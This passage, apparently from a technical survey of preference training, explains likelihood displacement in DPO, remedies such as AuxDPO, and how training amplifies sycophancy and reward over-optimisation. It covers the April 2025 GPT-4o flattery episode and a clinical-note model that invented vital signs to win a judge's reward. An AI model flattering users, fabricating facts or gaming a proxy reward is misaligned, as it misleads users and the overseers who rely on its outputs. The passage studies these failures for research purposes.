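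The largest fall was harmless, since the probability moved from "Yes" to "yes" and similar tokens. Training the models to prefer "No" to "Never" did more damage, because some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped supervised fine-tuning and when they used IPO instead of DPO, so displacement can occur without any of the causes proposed earlier.

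The explanation starts with the last layer of the network, which represents the context as a list of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the token's logit, the number that the softmax exponentiates. A DPO step moves the context's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. If the preferred token is "No" and the rejected token is "Never", the subtraction removes most of what their lists share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise the logit of "Yes".

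Suppose a toy model has one adjustable number, h, and raising h by 1 changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +1. Their probabilities start at 85%, 10% and 5%. Training raises h because that widens the gap between the preferred answer, "No", and the rejected answer, "Never". After h rises by 2, "No" is 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But the probability of "No" has fallen to 24%, while that of "Yes" has risen to 76%.

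For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H₁ be the sum of the context lists that the network produces as it reads through the preferred answer, and H₂ the same for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H₁·H₂ − ‖H₁‖²

This is the condition from the gradient step with the sign reversed and with H₁ and H₂ in place of the full gradients, so computing it takes only one pass through the data and no training. The derivation makes a large simplification by treating the context lists as if training could adjust each one freely, but the score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by their scores, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more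 the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Neither the number of edits separating two answers nor the similarity of their final context lists predicted these changes. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one.

### Training to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench collection. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one.

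After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts the models hadn't trained on. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Like "No" and "Never", the two answers had much in common, so when training made one refusal less likely, it also made refusals in general less likely. The answers came from the models being trained, so using a model's own outputs as training data doesn't by itself prevent displacement.

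### Pushing down unlikely answers

A different problem arises when the model would hardly ever write the rejected answers itself, as often happens with a fixed dataset from people or other models. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) studies how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. It splits the effect of one training step into three factors: the model's current predictions on the second example, the similarity of the two examples as the network represents them, and the push that the loss applies. For instance, training a network on an image of a handwritten 4 also makes it slightly more likely to call a 9 a 4, because the two digits look alike.

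Preference training pushes the rejected answer down. If a model chooses from a short list of answers, pushing one down lowers its logit and raises each other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability. The most probable of the other answers therefore gets the largest rise. The table shows one large downward step, applied either to an answer with 1% probability or to the most probable answer.

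| Answer | Before | After pushing down the unlikely answer | After pushing down the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| Preferred | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| Another answer | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Unlikely answer | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The unlikely answer had a probability of only 1%, but pushing it down lowered the preferred answer's probability by six percentage points and raised the most probable answer's by ten. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple classifier, the most probable of the remaining answers always gains probability. They say the others tend to lose it, and that this tendency is stronger when the model is already confident or the rejected answer is very unlikely.

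DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which can offset the squeeze. If the answers are one word long and the logits can move independently, the offset is complete. The preferred logit rises, the rejected logit falls by the same amount, and the others don't move. Longer preferred and rejected answers soon diverge from each other, after which the upward and downward pushes apply to different contexts and no longer cancel.

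Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of preferred answers, rejected answers and many variations on both while training language models with DPO, and none of these probabilities rose. They infer that probability shifted to whatever the models were already most likely to produce, and suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

Jian and colleagues saw part of this in a small test with the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and ran DPO with five correct ones as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended. But the model's most likely answer, which they had left out of both groups, also became more likely.

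Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced the squeeze in a classifier with three classes. After they trained it towards class 0, pushing down class 1 also lowered class 2, and only class 0 gained. In their analysis, negative steps enlarge the model's errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes the problem to rejected answers that are too easy. The loss on such a pair is already small, but the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient can remain large and noisy.

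### Spillover between pairs

All the pairs in a dataset train the same weights, so an update for one pair also changes the probabilities of answers in other pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, first consider what would happen without these interactions. An answer's probability would then rise whenever its win rate in the data exceeded the win rate the current model predicts. At the start of DPO, the model predicts a 50% chance of winning for each answer in a comparison, so an answer that won its only comparison should become more likely.

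They observed roughly this with a single pair. The preferred answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and most others barely changed, although an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they took one training step on a whole set of pairs, many of the preferred answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers in different pairs. The comparison between a single pair and a whole set supports that explanation, but it doesn't measure how much of the fall comes from other pairs and how much from similarity within each pair.

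Razin and colleagues' theory also allows for spillover, where training on other pairs makes a preferred answer less likely. The clearest case is when the preferred answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another. A stock phrase such as "It depends on your situation" could easily be preferred in one comparison and rejected in several. But their analysis shows that extra pairs can also make a preferred answer less likely without such a contradiction.

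### Balancing the two pushes

DPO gives the upward and downward pushes equal weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, ask which other weights would lower the rejected answer without lowering the preferred one. Any loss that depends only on the two log probabilities moves the weights in a direction of the form w₁·g₁ − w₂·g₂, so choosing a loss amounts to choosing w₁ and w₂. When the gradients overlap, both conditions hold if

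g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖² ≤ w₁/w₂ ≤ ‖g₂‖² / g₁·g₂

In the two-weight example, this range runs from 2 to 2.5. DPO and IPO both use a ratio of 1, which is too low, so the preferred answer falls. With w₁ = 2.25 and w₂ = 1, the preferred answer would rise by 0.25 and the rejected one would fall by 0.5. Above 2.5, both would rise. The range narrows as the gradients get closer in direction, and shrinks to a single value when they point the same way. No choice of weights can then raise the preferred answer while lowering the rejected one.

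These conditions describe one small training step on one pair of answers. Chen and colleagues use them to predict whether each answer's probability will rise or fall, but don't claim that the conditions predict the whole course of training.

### A cause that remains with perfect training

Better optimisation could in principle avoid all of these problems. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can still go wrong when training finds the exact minimum of the loss, labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited. This happens when the network can't express the true reward. DPO then projects that reward onto the ones the network can express, weighting each pair of answers by how often labellers compared them. As a result, DPO fits the frequently compared pairs well and the others badly.

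Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has only one parameter, θ:

q(A) = e^θ / Z, q(B) = e^(−θ) / Z, q(C) = 1 / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and the reference model has θ = 0, so each answer starts at one third. This policy can't raise A without lowering B. Since Z cancels, the differences in implicit reward are simple:

| Comparison | True difference in reward | Implicit difference | θ that would fit |
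|---|---|---|---|
| A minus C | 1 | βθ | 1/β |
| A minus B | −1 | 2βθ | −1/(2β) |
| B minus C | 2 | −βθ | −2/β |

No value of θ fits all three. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO chooses a θ close to 1/β. That correctly predicts how often A beats C, but it makes B, the best answer, the least likely. At β = 1, the results are:

| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
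|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with C | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A with B | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 2.42 |
| Tilted distribution, which this policy can't express | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% | 2.58 |

The failure can occur even when labellers compare every pair. If they compare A with B as often as B with C, DPO lowers B's probability and raises A's once they compare A with C more than about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. This happens even though labellers prefer B in most of the comparisons that include it. It is worse than ordinary displacement, where the preferred answer still becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help.

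Two-stage RLHF avoids this loss of reward if the reward model is accurate and the second stage finds the best available policy. The second stage can always choose the reference model, which has no KL penalty. The best policy must score at least as well after its penalty is subtracted, so its average reward is at least as high as the reference model's. The reward model doesn't have to share the policy's limitation, so it can represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1 exactly. If the reward model is wrong, the guarantee applies only to the predicted reward, not the true reward.

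### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, that gives each answer in the dataset an extra adjustable number, δ(y). The predicted preference then depends on the difference in implicit reward plus δ(y₁) − δ(y₂). These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a constraint, they could fit every label without any change to the policy, so AuxDPO restricts them to adjustments that wouldn't affect the RLHF solution, at least for small changes to the policy.

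In the three-answer example, the constraint is that A and B have the same δ. Setting θ = −1/(2β) fits the comparison of A with B. Setting the δ of A and B 1.5 higher than C's then fits the other two comparisons exactly. The proportion of comparisons for each pair no longer matters, as long as the data include enough different pairs. If labellers compared only A with C, many combinations of θ and δ would fit equally well.

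AuxDPO matches RLHF closely only when β is large, because the theory behind it uses straight-line approximations around the reference model. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and RLHF about −0.053. At β = 1, they give −0.5 and about −1, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half as far. DPO's failure in this example doesn't depend on the approximation, because the implicit differences are exactly proportional to θ. A small β, such as the 0.1 in the opening example, allows the policy to move well outside the region where the approximation is reliable.

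A full-sized network usually has far more weights than the dataset has answers, so the exact constraint will generally force every δ to zero, which doesn't happen in the toy example. In the version for large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, through a penalty on each batch, and stop the δ values from vanishing. This version is therefore less closely connected to their theorem.

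The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It scored 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training questions came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also had a significant advantage when training could change only the last block of the network or a small adapter, as we would expect if the problem is that the model can express too few rewards. The researchers compared AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants but not with two-stage RLHF, so these benchmarks don't show whether AuxDPO closes the gap between DPO and RLHF that it was designed to address.

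### How well do the remedies work?

Many developers add a supervised term to the DPO loss, usually a multiple of −log q(y₁), which pushes up the preferred answer's probability. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. But the combined loss fits both the labellers' choices and the text of the preferred answers, so even with perfect training the optimum is generally no longer the tilted distribution. Jian and colleagues nest supervised fine-tuning inside preference training and add a penalty when the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the preferred answer's. They report better results than DPO on reasoning and summarisation.

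Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates more by filtering the data than by adding the supervised term. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that lowered refusal rates again. Most of the discarded pairs must therefore have been useless or harmful for raising refusal rates. The filter mainly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, although only pairs with two refusals could teach a model to refuse more politely. Filtering also changes how often each pair of answers appears, which matters when the network can't express the true reward. In the three-answer example, removing comparisons of A with C would help, but removing comparisons of A with B would make the problem worse.

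To reduce this effect, Ren and Sutherland propose training on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones during supervised fine-tuning. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely when DPO begins, so lowering their probability squeezes the other answers less. In their experiments, reasonable answers lost probability more slowly, and the model's most likely answer gained less. Sampling new answers from the current policy also avoids very unlikely rejected answers, without first training the model to produce bad ones.

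Chen and colleagues use their range of weights in a method called reward calibration, which rescales the two pushes during training to keep their ratio near the middle of the range. Calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B. But SimPO scored 36.4 on the same model without calibration, so the method seems to have fixed a failed DPO run rather than produced an unusually good model. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO worked well, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3. Rescaled training also no longer follows the gradient of the DPO loss, so when labellers disagree, it may reach a different estimate of their preferences than ordinary DPO would.

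Luo and colleagues keep the loss but change the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights, which discourages movement in sharply curved directions. Their version shifts only the output layer's weights, so it adds almost no computation. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, sharpness-aware training made preferred answers more likely, stopped the model's most likely outputs from gaining probability, and slowed the fall in the probability of rejected answers.

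Of these methods, only AuxDPO is designed for the case where the network can't express the true reward. The evidence for all of them comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers used different datasets and measures, so their results don't establish a ranking.

### When a fall is harmless

A preferred answer should sometimes become less likely, because it may have been preferred only over a worse one. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer a probability of 10% and two mediocre ones 45% each, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives them 55%, 33% and 12%. If the two mediocre answers are compared, the preferred one therefore falls from 45% to 33% at the exact optimum. A method that kept every preferred answer from falling would miss this optimum, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the preferred answer isn't always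 best.

Some decline is even unavoidable if the reference model already matches the preferred answers well. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has made its distribution, a, the same as the distribution of the preferred answers. The average change in their log probability after further training is then

Σ a(y) · log( q(y)/a(y) ) = −KL(a‖q)

which is negative for any policy q that differs from a. This may help explain why, as Ren and Sutherland confirmed, preferred answers fall more during DPO when supervised fine-tuning has gone on for longer.

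Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily go to another. With an unsafe request, though, the main alternative to refusing is complying. Developers can't distinguish these cases using the log probabilities of the training pairs, so they have to sample new answers from the trained model and read them.

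## Which behaviours does preference training strengthen, including unwanted ones?

People who use a language model usually care more about its habits, such as how often it flatters them or how long its answers are, than about the probability of one particular answer. If training reaches the tilted distribution, a short calculation gives the way each habit depends on the reward.

### The covariance rule

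Let g(y) be any feature of an answer that we can write as a number. It could be the answer's length, or 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Write λ for 1/β, so that λ = 0 gives the reference model and a larger λ means stronger optimisation. The tilted distribution then satisfies

log p(y) = log a(y) + λ · r(y) − log Z

As λ increases, log Z grows at a rate equal to the current average reward. The log probability of an answer therefore changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average, so an answer gains probability exactly when its reward is above average. Adding up the effect over all answers gives

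d(average of g)/dλ = average of (g · r) − (average of g) · (average of r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of g with the reward under p. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have higher rewards, whether or not the raters meant to reward that feature.

For example, suppose 20% of the reference model's answers flatter the user, and flattery adds 0.3 to the reward of an otherwise equal answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller comparing two such answers picks the flattering one only 57% of the time. Tilting multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.3/β):

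| β | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

A bias that is easy to overlook in the labels can therefore become the model's usual behaviour.

Training can also make a feature more common even if raters don't reward it. Suppose raters reward only correctness and half of the reference model's answers are correct. If 60% of the correct answers are long but only 30% of the incorrect ones are, strong training raises the share of long answers from 45% to 60% by removing incorrect answers. The share rises no further because long correct answers get no more reward than short ones. Flattery has no such limit in the earlier example because it adds to the reward of any answer.

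*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the total change instead of the rate. The change equals the covariance of g with exp(r/β) under the reference model, divided by Z. When β is small, a few very high rewards have a lot of influence on this covariance, so light and heavy training can push a behaviour in opposite directions. Suppose half of the reference model's answers to a mistaken user agree with the mistake and half correct it. Every correction has a reward of 1, while 95% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 5% have a reward of 3. Agreement falls from 50% to 42% at β = 1 but rises to 74% at β = 0.5.

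Shapira and colleagues also conclude that the effect nearly vanishes if the reference model is confident enough to ignore the user's opinion. This protection is weak when β is small. With the same 0.3 bonus and β = 0.1, a model that flatters in 1% of its answers would end up flattering in 17%.

### How a reward for agreement arises

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues trace it to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data are unlimited, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

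Winning most comparisons isn't enough for preference training to strengthen a behaviour. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, their average log-odds of winning are about −0.1, so a few errors that almost no labeller accepts can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

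They then sampled several answers per prompt from a supervised fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the covariance rule predicts. Across all the prompts, a version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised one.

The preference data themselves seem modestly biased towards agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each pair of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and uses Bayesian logistic regression to predict which answer labellers chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although labellers also tended to prefer truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets,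 taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

These results are evidence against the idea that labellers simply like flattery. The bias could still be harmful, because training a model to maximise the reward can magnify a small difference, as it did when a 57% preference led to flattery in 83% of answers.

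Finished models often defer to users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests of seven model families in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with an incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). But tests of finished models can't separate the effect of preference training from that of earlier stages.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may hold the misconception. They haven't tested this, but products that learn from their own users' ratings collect labels this way.

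### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

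The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The covariance rule shows how this could happen. When developers add two rewards, the rewards' covariances with flattery also add. In an invented example, the main signal lowers the reward of a flattering answer by 0.2, user ratings raise it by 0.5, and the weights on the two signals sum to one. A 20% weight on user ratings leaves a net penalty of 0.06, while a 40% weight gives a net bonus of 0.08. Starting from 20% flattering answers with β = 0.1, training would lower their share to 12% with the smaller weight and raise it to 36% with the larger one.

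OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. Its user trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they were a poor check on the new reward signal. A model that won approval by flattery would do well on both the trials and the reward signal.

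OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal. The episode is consistent with the view that biased feedback produces sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from user ratings.

### Longer answers

The rule works for quantities as well as shares. Suppose the lengths of a reference model's answers are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and every extra 100 tokens adds 0.1 to the reward. Labellers would choose the longer of two answers 100 tokens apart only 52.5% of the time. The covariance of length with reward is 100² × 0.001 = 10, so at β = 0.1 the mean length rises by 10 / 0.1 = 100 tokens, to 300.

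Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cite earlier work in which DPO models' answers kept getting longer during training but stopped getting better after a certain point. In their own experiments, length alone predicted the implicit rewards of new answers better in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and better when β kept the policy closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model.

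Rafailov and colleagues tried to correct this by penalising length. The model then won more length-adjusted comparisons, but its quality still declined when it moved too far from the reference model. Length was therefore only one of the features that training strengthened at the expense of quality.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

A reward model estimates what people want, but imperfectly. Training against it favours answers that it rates highly, partly because they are good and partly because it overrates them. The estimated reward is called the proxy reward, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

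Random error alone doesn't cause true quality to fall. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, tilting raises both by the same amount, so half of the apparent improvement is real however small β becomes. For true quality to fall, the proxy must rate some bad answers highly. In this example, 59% of the reference model's answers are plain (true reward 0, proxy 0), 40% are good (1 on both) and 1% are bad answers that the reward model overrates (true reward −1, proxy 2).

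| β | Good answers | Bad answers that fool the reward model | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 62% | 4% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 13% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 79% | 1.78 | −0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The covariance rule explains both columns of averages. The average proxy reward can't fall, because its rate of change equals the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative. The average true reward rises as long as the two rewards are positively correlated across the answers the model currently gives. They are at first, when the model mostly chooses between plain and good answers, but they become negatively correlated once it mostly chooses between good and bad ones, and the average true reward then falls.

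*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect in an early set of experiments. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human labellers, so the researchers could score any answer without asking people. They optimised against proxy models of different sizes, either with reinforcement learning or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then declined. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

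gold reward = d · (c₁ − c₂ · log d), where d = √KL

The constants c₁ and c₂ varied smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the outcome for other sizes. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but over-optimised about as much. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold reward.

Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With small values of β, most runs performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

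The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO, as expected from its finite target. The 2022 curve fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the fit is only weak evidence for the 2022 formula.

Developers can't easily detect the decline from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the implicit rewards ranked pairs of answers had little or no correlation with summary quality. A drop in the probability of the preferred answers wasn't a clear warning either, because quality improved at first as the probability fell and worsened later.

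### Which answers should experts check?

If a judge is wrong about rare answers, checking a random sample of the model's answers will usually miss the errors. In the example above, 50 random answers have a 61% chance of containing none of the bad ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a method for choosing which answers experts should label. Developers then use the labels to correct an automatic judge before they train a model against it.

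The method rests on a bound on how much worse the final model can be than one trained on the experts' own scores. Measured by the reward objective with its KL penalty,

shortfall ≤ (1/(2β)) · coverage · variance of the judge's remaining errors

Coverage is the largest ratio, over all answers and plausible trained models, of the probability that the model gives an answer to the probability that the experts check it. The envelope makes this ratio as small as possible. Its probability for each answer is the highest that any plausible trained model could give, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

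In a simple version, the judge's scores for any two answers are off by at most S relative to each other. If a model trained against the uncorrected judge gives an answer probability s, then the highest plausible probability is

s / ( s + (1 − s) · exp(−S/β) )

If two answers are at 99% and 1%, and S is three times β, the rarer answer receives 14% of the experts' attention instead of 1%.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes and on sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. Its error rate was 3.1%. Tilting the model at β = 0.25 towards a judge that rewarded agreement raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the labelled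 answers were correct. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

In the clinical test, Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of medical appointments. The judge rewarded completeness, including documented vital signs. In one case, the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that invented a blood pressure of 120/80 and several other values. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model rewrite the judge's scoring rules based on those labels, and trained with DPO using the corrected judge. GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than physicians, supplied the reference quality scores.

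| Source of the eight notes | DPO updates | Completeness (original judge) | Quality (reference) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| Original model | 32 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.5% |
| Original model | 64 | 0.860 | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| Original model | 128 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Envelope | 32 | 0.831 | 0.659 | 0.5% |
| Envelope | 64 | 0.846 | 0.666 | 2.1% |
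| Envelope | 128 | 0.852 | 0.658 | 1.0% |

With notes from the original model, completeness kept rising while quality fell, which is over-optimisation. Envelope sampling prevented most of the fall in quality, but the result was barely better than the untrained model.

The theory's bound applies to the trivia test but not to the clinical notes, because it assumes that training produces the exact tilted distribution. In the trivia test, the researchers calculated that distribution from the two answers' probabilities and did no training. For the clinical notes, they ran at most 128 steps of DPO, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and used 32 comparisons among notes that the original model had written. Any difference above 0.01 in the judge's score counted as a certain preference, so the labels recorded which note was better but not by how much. With such labels, the outcome of DPO depends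 on when training stops. The support for the clinical results is therefore only experimental, from three runs per condition.

A simpler method, labelling answers from a model trained against the uncorrected judge, also worked in both experiments because that model often produced the overrated answers. The envelope did better in simulations where the judge overrated several rare answers to different degrees. In theory, it also helps when the judge underrates common answers, because a model trained against that judge would stop producing them.

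### What carries over to new subjects

Developers collect preferences on some subjects and release the model trained on them for use on many others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained base models on one kind of material and tested them on another. For summarisation, they used preferences about summaries of Reddit posts for training and news articles for testing. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano chose Llama-3.1-8B's summary over the reference summary.

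| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

Most of DPO's improvement over supervised fine-tuning on Reddit carried over to news articles, with gains of 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises, because its score drops by 32 points from Reddit to news while GRPO's drops by only 4. But the two methods scored almost equally on news, and DPO's drop is larger because it did much better on Reddit.

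A model's win rate can also drop only slightly on a new subject even though training barely helped there. When the same model learned from preferences about engineering answers, DPO's win rates on engineering and cooking questions were only two points apart, but DPO had raised the engineering score from 54.6% to 64.0% and the cooking score only from 61.4% to 62.0%. The model had also picked up an engineer's style. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, it explained how the vegetables keep fat from smoking and catching fire. A judge instructed to penalise answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum lowered the DPO model's score by almost 4 points.

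In some runs, safety training on one type of harm carried over to another. The base model OLMo-3-7B gave safe answers to 36% of prompts about cybercrime and 48% of prompts about violence. After KTO on cybercrime data alone, those rates rose to 75% and 76%. DPO on the same data raised them to 55% and 58%.

The most effective approach on news articles was to train on answers that a larger model wrote about the new subject. With supervised fine-tuning alone, this raised Llama's win rate to 83% but made its responses much less varied. After supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, 95.6% of OLMo's responses about violence were safe. Adding DPO, with those answers as the preferred ones, lowered that to 63.1%, while adding KTO kept it above 95%.

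## Does a fine-tuned model keep the base model's predictive accuracy and calibration?

If a fine-tuned model still describes some population of text, it should predict new text from that population well, which researchers measure with perplexity. Its confidence in an answer should also match how often answers given with that confidence are right, which they measure with calibration error.

### Perplexity

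Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average −log probability of the text's tokens. In the earlier example, the model gave the text "It rained" a probability of 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. That text has three tokens, counting the end-of-text token, so the model's perplexity on it is the cube root of 2,000, about 12.6. Choosing each token at random from about 12.6 equally likely options would give the text the same probability.

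The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy per token, so a rise in perplexity on a text means the model's distribution has moved away from that text's distribution.

Exact conditioning also raises the loss on ordinary web text, so a rise there doesn't refute the Bayesian reading of RLHF. If the reference model matches the text perfectly, moving to the tilted distribution adds log Z − (average reward)/β to the average loss per answer. In the Boris Frump example with β = 1, that is 1.07 − 0.30 = 0.77, so a typical continuation becomes about half as probable. The kind of text that developers fine-tune a model to produce is a harder test of the Bayesian reading.

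### Base models and RLHF models in 2024

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo to versions trained with RLHF, such as Llama 2 Chat, on nine corpora that included both kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Corpora |
|---|---|
| Common pretraining text | Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers |
| Text published after the models' development | BBC news, new scientific papers |
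| Instructions with answers | Humpback |
| Conversations with assistants | OASST1, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collections |

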